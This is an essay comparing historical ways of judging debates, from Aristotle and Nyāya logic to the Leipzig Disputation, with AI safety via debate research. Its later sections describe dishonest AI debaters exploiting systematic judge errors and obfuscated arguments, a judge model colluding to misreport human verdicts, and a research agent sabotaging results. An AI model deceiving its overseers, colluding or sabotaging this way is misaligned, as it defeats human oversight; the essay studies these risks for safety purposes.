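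Aristotle thinks truth needs help to win. He thinks people should learn to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly, not so that they can persuade anyone of what is wrong. If the honest speaker has this training, the judge can be untrained.

But these remarks apply only to rhetoric, which Aristotle says deals with matters that people deliberate on without an art or system to guide them. One such matter is whether a city should trust a man who asks for a bodyguard. Aristotle warns that the more correctly speakers handle a specialised subject, the further they move away from rhetoric. His confidence in lay listeners therefore doesn't directly answer Socrates' example of the doctor, since medicine has an art to guide it.

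Aristotle also says that the listeners can't take in a complicated argument at a glance or follow a long chain of reasoning. His remedy is to shorten the argument and let the audience supply what it already knows. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everyone knows about the crown. This works well when the missing steps are familiar. When they aren't, the speaker must either include them and lose the audience, or leave them out and ask for its trust. Suppose it takes twelve unfamiliar steps to argue for the truth and two to argue for a rival falsehood. The truth may then be easier to prove to someone who can follow both arguments, but the lay judge will find the falsehood easier to believe. Aristotle partly concedes this when he says that some people can't be instructed, and that even the most exact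 knowledge won't make it easy to convince them.

Much of Aristotle's advice is about protecting judges from speakers and from their own feelings. He says that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He approves of the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade speakers to stray from the essentials. He also wants the law to leave judges as little as possible to decide, because he thinks a few sensible lawmakers are easier to find than many sensible judges. He adds that lawmakers have time to think, while courts decide at short notice, and that lawmakers deal with future cases in general, while a judge may like or hate the particular people in front of him.

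The judge's main remaining task is to decide what happened, since no lawmaker can know that in advance. The litigants should confine themselves to the facts. If the law hasn't settled whether an act was serious or unjust, the judge must decide for himself and not take instruction from the litigants. For example, a lay judge wouldn't have to invent property law to decide whether one of two neighbours moved a boundary stone.

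Aristotle observes that people with nothing at stake may not pay attention, which complicates the requirement in the Indian lists that judges be free from attachment. In a political assembly, he says, people decide about their own vital interests, so they guard against irrelevant talk. In a court they decide about someone else's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and surrender to the speakers instead of judging between them. However, a stake improves attention only when the judge stands to gain from getting the answer right. A citizen who will drown if the harbour wall fails wants the truth about the wall, but one whose brother is bidding to build it may want his brother to win the contract.

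### Many judges, and judges who use the thing

In the *Politics* Aristotle states Socrates' second premise almost word for word. He says it would seem strange for inferior people to have authority over more important matters than good people do. Yet in some cities ordinary citizens elected the highest officials and called them to account afterwards. He defends this practice by arguing that the power belongs to the court or the assembly, not to its individual members, and that the whole body may be as good as the experts or better.

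He compares this to a feast to which many people contribute, which can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. He says the many judge music and poetry better than a single man does, because each understands some part and together they understand the whole. The same might be true of jurors in a dispute about a collapsed granary. One might know timber, another might know that wet grain swells, and a third might have been at the harvest and remember that the witness was not there. None of them could judge the case alone, but together they may judge it well if they tell one another what they know.

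Aristotle says only that the principle contains an element of truth, and he doubts that it holds for every body of people, since the same argument would seem to apply to animals. He adds that the many are useful when they combine with better citizens, as coarse food mixed with a little pure food can be more wholesome than the pure food alone. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison to a shared feast, which needs only contributions that differ. If the many are like coarse food, which needs something better mixed in, a lay panel would need a few competent members.

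The company in Callias's house is much like the guests at Aristotle's feast, who each contribute something different. Alcibiades notices evasions, Prodicus knows about words, and Critias sees who is taking sides. They could have made a fair panel if they had compared what they noticed, but they cheered instead when Protagoras made his point about Simonides.

Aristotle then considers the objection that only someone who could heal a patient can judge whether a doctor healed him properly, and that in general only experts can judge experts. He gives two answers besides the one about numbers. The first is that there are three kinds of physician: the ordinary practitioner, the physician of a higher class, and the intelligent person who has studied medicine. People credit the third kind with the power of judging as much as they do the professionals. This is an important concession to the lay judge,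 although this person, while less skilled than a doctor, has studied the subject.

The other answer is that in some arts the maker isn't the best judge of the product. The householder judges a house better than the builder does, the pilot a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest a feast better than the cook. In these examples the judge finds out how good the product is by using it, so a pilot will discover that a rudder sticks whatever the carpenter says about the joinery.

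The guest at the feast is uncomfortably like the children on the bench, who also preferred what tasted good. Both judge taste reliably, but both go wrong if asked whether the food is good for their health. A patient, who in a sense uses medicine, is in between. He knows whether his pain has gone, but not whether it would have gone anyway or what the treatment will do to him in ten years. The user has authority only about results he can observe, and many debates concern questions whose results nobody will observe. Protagoras and Socrates were arguing about virtue, and it isn't clear who would count as the user of a theory of virtue.

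### Equals without a judge

Socrates thought an equal judge superfluous because equals can keep each other in order, and Aristotle wrote rules for doing so in the *Topics*. He distinguishes teaching, competition and joint inquiry. A learner should say what he thinks. In a competition, the questioner tries to appear to have affected the answerer, and the answerer tries to appear unaffected. Aristotle says nobody had yet worked out what the answerer should and shouldn't grant in discussions held to test and examine ideas, so he proposes to do it himself.

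In these discussions one person defends a thesis and the other asks questions, trying to get answers that imply the opposite of the thesis. Aristotle describes the questioner's job as driving the answerer to the most extravagant paradoxes that the thesis commits him to. The answerer tries to show that the paradoxes result from the thesis and are not his fault.

An answerer can wreck the exchange by refusing every premise. Aristotle's rule against this is that a good argument moves from more acceptable premises to a less acceptable conclusion. Suppose the answerer defends the claim that wealth is always harmful, which most people reject. The questioner must then prove that wealth is sometimes harmless, which most people accept. If he asks the answerer to grant that rich cities produce the best poets, the answerer may refuse, because this is more doubtful than the conclusion. But if he asks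 whether a starving man is better off when he can buy bread, the answerer ought to say yes, since hardly anyone would deny it. When the thesis is the answerer's own opinion and most people have no view on it, he judges premises by what he himself finds acceptable. When he speaks for somebody else, he answers as that person would. Someone defending Heraclitus must refuse to grant that opposites can't belong to the same thing at the same time, even if he believes they can't.

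The rule gives both parties a standard that neither controls, which is part of what a judge would provide. The rest depends on the parties' attitude. Aristotle calls discussion a common business and says that a person who hinders it is a bad partner, whether by asking contentious questions or by refusing to grant the obvious. Because the result depends on both sides, he judges the argument separately from the person who made it. A questioner facing a stubborn answerer may do as well as anyone could and still end up with a poor argument.

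The Nyāya philosophers similarly let truth-seekers debate without a judge, but Aristotle is more open about how badly this can go. He thinks that people who practise together can't refrain from contentious argument, so he advises his reader not to argue with everyone or practise on the man in the street. He considers it fair, though not good form, to try anything against a person who will try anything to avoid seeming beaten. Aristotle's reader therefore picks a decent opponent so that nobody has to enforce the rules, whereas the physician of the *Carakasaṃhitā* picked a weak one in order to win.

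Even decent partners use some tricks. Aristotle recommends that the questioner hide where he is going, chiefly in contests but to some degree in other discussions too. He can ask for his premises out of order, so the answerer doesn't see how they fit together. He can seem not to care about the reply he most wants. He can raise an objection against himself to look candid, and he can add pointless questions, because a falsehood is harder to spot among them. These methods have an honest use, since an answerer who can't see the consequences will say what he really thinks. But they would also let a questioner slip in a false premise, and only the answerer is in a position to catch it.

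Aristotle also assumes that the two disputants have listeners. He advises the questioner, once he has the premises he needs, to state the conclusion rather than ask whether it follows. If he asks and the answerer says no, the listeners may think the questioner has proved nothing. So the listeners' opinion matters, and an equal's refusal to admit defeat can mislead them.

Aristotle also says that people arguing for practice and examination must sometimes reason to false conclusions and from false premises, because a person may believe a falsehood more firmly than the truth. A questioner who starts from what the answerer believes can then show that the answerer's beliefs conflict, but not which of them to give up.

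In the *Gorgias* Socrates sets the same standard for himself. He tells Polus, a younger speaker who admires Gorgias, that a crowd of respectable witnesses proves nothing, and that he will have achieved nothing unless Polus himself agrees with him. This makes the opponent the judge, and an opponent is hard to satisfy. But opponents can also give way for bad reasons. Socrates had earlier led Gorgias into a contradiction by getting him to say that he would teach justice to any pupil who didn't know it. Polus protests that Gorgias said so only because he was ashamed to deny it in public. Polus may be wrong, but his objection was reasonable, and it came from a bystander who was nobody's superior, after both debaters had passed over it.

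### The master's determination

Medieval universities routinely provided the superior judge that Socrates thought impossible to find. In a formal disputation, a master set the question and presided. A junior scholar, the respondent, defended a position against objections. Afterwards, often at a later session, the master gave his determination, which was his own answer to the question and his replies to the opposing arguments.

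In a determination, the master answered the question and didn't have to name a winner, so it was not quite a verdict. He could supply a better argument if the respondent had defended a true thesis with a bad one, or tell both sides that they had missed the point. A medieval master would have answered the mistaken objection himself, whereas Dharmakīrti's judge could only declare that nobody had won.

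The master had to know the subject at least as well as anyone in the room, and he gave reasons that others could examine. It was harder for him to be neutral, because the respondent was often his own student and might be defending a view learned from him. This hardly matters for training, since a student still gets the practice even if the determination is unfair. It matters more if people outside the school want to know which side was right, because they would be relying on the judgment of someone who may have taught one side its view.

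The arrangement also works only where everyone agrees who is senior. Students have masters, but two masters from rival universities have no superior whom both must respect. A dispute between them has the same problem that Socrates raised about Protagoras, as happened at Leipzig in 1519.

### Leipzig, 1519

The Leipzig Disputation began as a quarrel about Martin Luther's theses on indulgences. Johannes Eck, a theologian from Ingolstadt and a formidable debater, had criticised them, and Andreas Karlstadt, the dean of theology at Luther's university, Wittenberg, defended Luther. From 27 June to 15 July, Eck debated Karlstadt and Luther himself in the Pleissenburg, a castle in Leipzig. Duke George of Saxony sanctioned and attended the debate. He could provide a hall and keep order, much like the king in the Indian scheme, but he was not a theologian and he opposed Luther.

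Before debating theology, the parties argued about how to record the debate. According to the Saxon State Archive (Sächsisches Staatsarchiv), Karlstadt insisted that notaries write down every word. Eck complained that this would encourage people to read out prepared texts and asked that they speak freely, in the "Italian" manner, but he lost. On 26 June he and Karlstadt agreed that four notaries would keep the record, that each side would get a copy, and that nobody would publish it without the consent of both. Luther and Eck signed on 4 July.

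Eck, Karlstadt and Luther did not agree on judges until 14 July, when the arguments were over and only the closing ceremony remained. They chose the University of Erfurt to decide between Eck and Karlstadt, and Erfurt and the University of Paris together to decide between Eck and Luther. By then each man had heard his opponents at length and could guess which faculties might favour him. Agreeing so late was risky, because without judges there would have been no verdict, and anyone who thought he had done badly had a reason to block an agreement.

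The choice had several advantages. Both universities had panels of learned theologians, and both parties had accepted them, as the Indian authors required. Working from the notaries' record, the theologians would have the time that Aristotle thought courts lacked, and nobody's voice or manner would sway them. The record also wouldn't show who had thought of each argument. Leipzig University recounts Eck's fury at Luther's colleague Philip Melanchthon, who sat behind Luther whispering and passing him notes. The Leipzig theologians chosen to help Eck reportedly sat beside him and slept. Judges who only read the arguments would have no reason to care who had helped or who had slept, but they couldn't ask the debaters what they had meant.

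Finding judges without a prior commitment was harder. Luther had studied at Erfurt, which gave Eck some cause for worry, but the subject of the debate was a greater difficulty. *Bericht über die Leipziger Disputation 1519*, on the Bavarian culture portal bavarikon, describes how the question of which church authorities were valid came to dominate the debate. Shortly before the debate, Luther had claimed that the pope's primacy rested on human, not divine, right. At Leipzig he declared that neither pope nor council had the highest authority in matters of faith.

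A theologian judging between Luther and Eck would have had to decide which sources were authoritative. If he took the decrees of popes and councils as binding, Luther had already lost. If he accepted only scripture, he would have had to disregard much of Eck's evidence. A Buddhist and a Brahmin knew from the start that they accepted no common authority, whereas Luther and Eck discovered this only during their debate at Leipzig. A judge from outside theology, such as a lawyer or a merchant, might have cared less about the pope's position, but he would have struggled to assess an argument about what the early councils had meant.

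The two universities did little to settle the matter. Erfurt, as far as anyone knows, never gave a decision. Paris condemned Luther in 1521, almost two years after the debate. The universities of Cologne and Louvain, which the debaters hadn't chosen, condemned him much sooner. The Paris judgment might have been the same however well Luther had argued, since most theology faculties of the time could hardly have endorsed his position on popes and councils. Erfurt's silence is harder to interpret. Its theologians may have been divided, or seen no advantage in offending either side.

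Meanwhile, both camps considered themselves the winners. Eck, Karlstadt and Luther had agreed to keep the record private unless both sides consented, but an eyewitness's account was printed at Erfurt that same year, and Melanchthon's reports helped to spread Luther's views. Readers could judge the debate long before Paris reached a decision, and few of them knew as much theology as the debaters.

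## The case for a judge weaker than the debaters

A beginner at the board game Go can tell which of two professionals won by checking that both kept to the rules and counting the score, even though she can't tell whether a particular move was good when it was played. Irving and colleagues use this example to explain how a weak judge could supervise strong debaters. If a move is bad, a strong opponent will show why by beating it, so the beginner doesn't need to foresee the refutation. The example counts against the view of Plato's Socrates, who wouldn't let an inferior preside over his betters.

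An argument has no score to count, so Irving and colleagues rely instead on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar's story has to stay consistent with everything his opponent might raise, and a single inconsistency is enough to refute it. They tried this informally with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest player says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass and the animal is a dog. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each answer commits the liar to more claims about the photograph, until they disagree about a single pixel that one of them can reveal.

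Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play. But this was casual play, and the photograph could settle any dispute about a pixel. Many disputes have no comparable evidence to settle them. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of debate.

### The complexity result

The mathematical part of the case replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question twice as long takes about four times as many steps. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation and call the class of yes-or-no problems such an algorithm can solve P.

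With one debater to help, the judge can check solutions it couldn't find alone. Someone who could never solve a huge sudoku can check a finished one, and the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check form the class NP. But some questions have no solution that a debater can simply hand over. The claim that White can force checkmate in two moves, for example, depends on every reply Black might make, so showing White's first move isn't enough to prove it.

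With a second debater, the judge doesn't have to check every possible reply to the first. Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge H looks at the question q and both statements. Alice deserves to win if some x succeeds against every y, or in logical notation, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If a reply exists that defeats Alice, a perfect Bob will find it, and the judge has to look at only that one.

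Each further exchange adds another "for some" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can bring the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves, and counting exactly the primes below an enormous number. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than P or NP, although nobody has proved it.

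The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that whoever designs the debate can choose a judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Even so, the theorem answers the general form of Socrates' objection, since a judge can be vastly weaker than the debaters and still give correct verdicts. But human judges also get tired and misread, and the theorem doesn't cover those weaknesses.

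### Adding up 1,024 receipts

Suppose the treasurer of a charity states the total of 1,024 receipts and an auditor says it is wrong. The judge has time to check only one receipt, so the treasurer gives a subtotal for each half. If the total is false, at least one of the subtotals must be false too. The auditor, who has added up the receipts herself, points to a false one, and the treasurer has to split that half again. After ten splits a single receipt is left, and the judge compares it with the treasurer's figure. If the treasurer is honest, the receipt will match, because every subtotal the auditor could have chosen is correct. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting primes, where the debaters keep halving a range until the judge has to test just one number.

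A calculator can check that the subtotals add up. If the judge randomly misreads the last receipt 10% of the time, the verdict is right 90% of the time, even with a million receipts.

The judge is less reliable if he also does the ten additions in his head, makes mistakes at the same rate, and ends the debate when he thinks he has found an error. An honest treasurer then wins only if he gets eleven checks in a row right, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the power of eleven, or about 31%. A lying treasurer who gets all her additions right and hides the lie in one receipt wins only if the judge passes ten correct additions and then misreads that receipt, which has a chance of about 3.5%. These verdicts are no use to a charity that wants to know whether its treasurer is honest, but they would still work for training, because honest treasurers win nine times as often as liars.

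Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the judge always reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, and only one receipt is for £1. The treasurer enters it as £7 and reports every other receipt truthfully. The auditor has to lead the judge to that receipt because no other figure is false. The judge reads a 7 and finds for the treasurer, and would do so however often they repeated the debate. He can read the other 1,023 of the 1,024 receipts correctly, but this 99.9% accuracy doesn't help when the treasurer can choose which receipt to lie about.

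Irving and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw a digit and argued over what it was, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. Its errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly about the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably helped the liar, because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater therefore could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

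### What the judge still needs

The judge in these examples must get small checks right but doesn't need to know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree on three statements about things called functors and disagree about whether a fourth follows. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is may still see that it follows, just as he could if the statements used another unfamiliar noun. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, with good reason. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't, and the judge would depend on the opponent to point it out.

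Barnes and Christiano recruited human judges online for debates about physics problems (*Debate update*, 2020). Many of the verdicts were poor, partly because the judges were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition made sure that the debate problems would be hard for the judges. Varadarāja wanted judges versed in both sides' doctrines and would have rejected all of these people, but he would have recognised the concern about attention and reasoning.

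The judge also has to follow the protocol when he is inclined not to. In AI debate, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent made other points. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one will still believe the moving argument after the misleading one has been refuted. He may also favor whichever conclusion he already believed. In either case, a debater can refute the false step and still lose, so winning is no longer reliable evidence of being right.

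A stake in the outcome would be at least as damaging in this judge as in one of Varadarāja's judges. The whole case depends on one receipt, so a judge who is the treasurer's brother has to lie only once. But other people can easily look at that receipt and catch him. An Indian panel that weighed two long speeches about the soul would have been much harder to check.

The hardest requirement is that the judge have no errors a debater can exploit. This is hard to test because a sample of ordinary cases may contain none of the cases a liar would choose. Judge hacking can also happen without anyone knowing that the error exists.

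### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The auditor won because she knew which half was false. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument in which nobody, including the debater, knows which part is false. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A mathematical test can quickly show that a number this large has factors without finding any. Suppose the dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has none, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and the number is far too large for that. If he guesses, the dishonest debater splits the range again.

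Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. Their general recipe is more worrying. A debater has to defend an answer, whether or not it is true. He picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it implies his answer. If the answer is false, one of these statements is also false, but he doesn't know which. He then defends each statement in the same way.

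In the version for formal logic, ten rounds produce 1,024 final statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The treasurer's accounts also had one false entry in 1,024, but the auditor led the judge straight to it. In the formal logic version the opponent can only guess, so a single check finds the flaw in about one debate in a thousand.

It is hard to write a rule for judging long arguments. If the critic has to find the flaw or lose, obfuscated falsehoods will usually win. But if the critic can win just by insisting that a long argument has a flaw somewhere, true arguments will lose too, because honest debaters also need long arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial honest arguments for two of their physics problems, and each had about twenty or thirty statements while still far from complete. They found that the judge often had to be at least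 99% sure of the final statements to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

The researchers report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. This evidence is fairly limited and comes from one subject. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, people made these arguments in ordinary language, and the problem doesn't seem to depend on any peculiarity of large numbers.

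A more learned judge wouldn't necessarily do better. If two experts can't find the false statement, a third with the same training probably can't either, but he may recognise that the argument is suspicious. Someone who has solved many physics problems can sense that an approach will go wrong without being able to explain why to a layperson. An expert judge could act on that feeling, whereas a lay judge needs reasons he can follow. This is one of the better arguments for a learned judge, and it doesn't require him to know anything that the debaters don't.

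Barnes and Christiano also describe the damage in terms of computational complexity. If the debaters have only polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in the class MA, named after Merlin, who offers a proof, and Arthur, who checks it with the help of some coin tosses. Merlin must be able to write down the whole proof. The hope behind the 2018 theorem was that a debate, by following just one branch, could settle arguments far too large to write down.

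### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit on the size of arguments and try to save the judge's time within it. Their example is an AI system that drafts a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. One debater writes out the reasoning behind the contract in steps that a person could check. The other points to a step it says is wrong, and a person judges that step. Under the conditions of their theorems, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

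Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest debater who has to write out every step of his argument. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors by ruling out one range after another, he would have to write down every division, and there are far too many. But the requirement also burdens honest debaters. A physician who recognises a rare disease at a glance would have to justify her diagnosis in steps, each of which a layperson could check with enough care. If she can't, she can't use her knowledge in the debate, however reliable it is.

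The 2023 theorems also give a reason to use two debaters instead of one. Mathematicians have shown that a weak checker can verify enormous computations by questioning a single untrusted prover. Those results fail when the computation has to consult a black box, which gives answers but can't be inspected. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors restore efficient checking by having two provers compete.

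These theorems treat human judgement as an oracle that answers any question in a single step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model, with the aim of settling many kinds of problem with few questions to the oracle. The model is convenient, but it assumes away one of the main worries about a weak judge, because it defines the right answer to each small question as whatever the human would say. If the judge reads a 1 as a 7, the theorem treats the receipt as being for £7. The theorems protect against a debater who misrepresents what people would conclude after a long and careful examination, but not against those people being wrong.

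However, the oracle may be inconsistent. One of the 2023 protocols is for human judgements that vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) outlines it. One debater states the probability of each next step, and the other can stop the debate at any probability she disputes. The judge then settles that probability with the oracle's help. Asking the oracle repeatedly will average out random variation, but if everyone makes the same mistake, more answers only make the wrong probability look more certain.

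### Putting probabilities on the parts

Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the treasurer's method, which is that most receipts never have to be examined. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep this advantage in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down the same way, and only the last round uses human judgement. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more the larger the error.

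Suppose Alice's argument has four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most about six points. Alice gains very little this way because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

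Bob could abuse this by doubting everything, including what is true. An honest Alice can then pick a subclaim she knows is true and say that his figure is too low. The possible reward grows with each round, so she wins more when Bob or the human judge confirms the truth than she lost earlier. The largest reward therefore depends on the human judge's one answer, so a systematic error in that answer is especially useful to a liar.

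The protocol works for Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed, the majority doesn't change. A chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold is much more fragile, because a doubt of one in a thousand about each step is compatible with near certainty that at least one is wrong. The protocol rejects a true conclusion if Alice can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

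This seems right for training, where a wrong approval is the worse mistake. But the protocol's usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Medical evidence often accumulates as the drug example suggests. A long program can fail because of one line, though good tests may provide the redundancy that the code lacks.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the extra amount rises roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so the splits have to be small. According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the present co-authors found and fixed the error.

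### Counting what the judge reads

Even a judge who makes no mistakes has limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest such number a problem's debate query complexity.

Their main technique treats a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If she has cheated, Bob gives the address of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address and three bits: the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the address takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23 in all. Doubling the circuit adds only one more bit.

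The same technique works on the judge's own reasoning. If a judge would normally have to read a long debate and work out who won, Alice can write out that working too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. So any problem a debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge can also be settled with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That number can't be much lower, because a problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires the judge to read at least about log₂ n bits. Even a judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, must read at least log₂ n − 3.

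Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic as a general figure, because their own bound is about 43 bits if working out the winner takes a circuit with a trillion gates. This is still very little reading, but the judge has to do it perfectly. With an independent 1% chance of misreading each bit, he would read all of 23 bits correctly only about 79% of the time. If he gets the gate's address wrong, he will probably check a gate that has no error and rule for the dishonest debater.

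The 2026 results also go back to assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they don't answer Barnes and Christiano's objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have realistic limits, and whether it can do so when it is a language model whose workings the debaters can't use in their arguments.

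### The human judges in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest. To explain the judges' role, they imagine an impossibly long procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and has a judge decide each line. A good debate should give nearly the same answer as this procedure. If the judges' errors would lead the full procedure to a wrong answer, a debate that imitates it well will give a wrong answer too.

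Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training, as they do with the treasurers, where honesty wins less than a third of the time but is still a better strategy than lying. They therefore ask for a limit on systematic error in the human judges' verdicts, which must not be too far from the truth. Because people can't judge every debate, an AI model has to imitate them, and its verdicts must not differ too much, systematically, from the ones they would have given.

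The evidence for the human part would come from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may do worse elsewhere. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers could test the judges for known biases, but those tests could miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the systematic error would have to be. They simplify the task by excluding questions that involve value judgements, and they expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research than in other fields. They still consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the case, and the experiments they cite had shown gains mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

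Their main fear about the AI model that imitates the human judges is that it might deliberately misreport human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. This is the old requirement of impartiality, applied to a judge that might have aims of its own. They suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but leave open whether the tests would work on a very capable model. If they don't, they are optimistic that the safety case's other measures against deception would also cover the judge. A weaker judge has an advantage here because it is easier to show that it couldn't deceive in this way.

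They also point to a problem with showing the judge so little. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. In one subclaim, "the new method is more reliable" could mean that it crashes less often, and in the next, that its results are more accurate. A judge who sees only one subclaim can't notice the change. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will.

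The safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for judges who miss some bad actions. They assume that some fraction of the agent's actions will be wrong, treat each of those as if the agent had chosen it to do the most harm, and argue that so few bad actions couldn't add up to a disaster. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are bad, about ten could contribute to sabotage, which is tolerable if sabotage would take fifty. This argument works only where single mistakes do little damage, and they say that even there it isn't strong with current techniques. An agent that could cause a catastrophe with one action would need a much better judge or some other safeguard.

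One improvement they suggest is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. The auditor could then object to any receipt with a handwritten 1 on it. But a liar would want to block the question that would expose him. Someone would therefore have to decide which objections were fair, and would need to know something about the judge's weaknesses to do so.

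## Knowledge of the rules: what the judge must know and what the protocol can do instead

Indian judges ran a debate as well as deciding it, so they had to know its rules thoroughly. In AI debate, researchers write many of the rules into software and put others into the judge's instructions. Two experiments took this approach with reading questions about a science fiction story that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues mainly used people as debaters, while Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models. The table compares these experiments with the Indian scheme, mostly as Udayana describes it in Sudo's translation.

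| Job | Indian debate | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the order of speech | The judges | The protocol: both debaters write their openings at the same time, then either take turns or keep writing at the same time |
| Limiting length | Presumably the judges, who settle the procedure | Software, with a limit of 750 characters or 150 words a turn |
| Keeping a record | A clerk, in Varadarāja's version | Software |
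| Ruling on faults | The judges, often after a debater complains | Nobody as a separate job, though the judge may hold a fault against a debater |
| Questioning the parties | The judges | The judge, in some versions |
| Checking evidence | The judges, from their own learning | Software, which marks quotations that match the text |
| Deciding | The judges say who has lost | The judge picks an answer or gives each answer a probability |
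| Explaining the result | The judges, to the loser and the public | Human judges may write explanations for the researchers, but training needs only the verdict |

Software can also hide things that a judge would notice in person. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so they showed judges the speeches only when both were ready. Otherwise, judges might have guessed right more often by noticing the delay rather than by assessing the arguments.

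### Points of defeat

The twenty-two points of defeat in the *Nyāyasūtra* cover both bad reasoning and bad conduct. Vidyabhusana (1913), in *Nyaya Sutras*, calls them "occasions for rebuke" and gives them English names such as "saying too little", "saying too much" and "silence". Another is the meaningless statement, for which *The Nyaya theory of Knowledge* gives the example "abracadabra".

One point of defeat is changing one's reason after an objection. Suppose a man argues that there is fire on the mountain because something grey is rising from it. His opponent objects that mist is also grey, and the man replies that he meant something grey that smells of burning. Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 03*, regards such a change as a confession that the first reason was unsound. Under the book's general definition of a point of defeat, the debater loses if his rival points out the fault.

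Another is called "admission of the opponent's position". Prets (2003), in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder*, explains it with a six-step debate from the *Nyāyasūtra*, which Vātsyāyana reconstructs as follows.

1. The proponent argues that sound is not eternal, because it arises directly after an effort, as a pot does.
2. The opponent calls this inconclusive. An effort can also reveal something that already existed, so sound may be eternal.
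3. The proponent replies that the objection is inconclusive too.
4. The opponent says that this reply has the same fault.
5. The proponent points out that the opponent has thrown the charge back without answering it, and has therefore accepted it.
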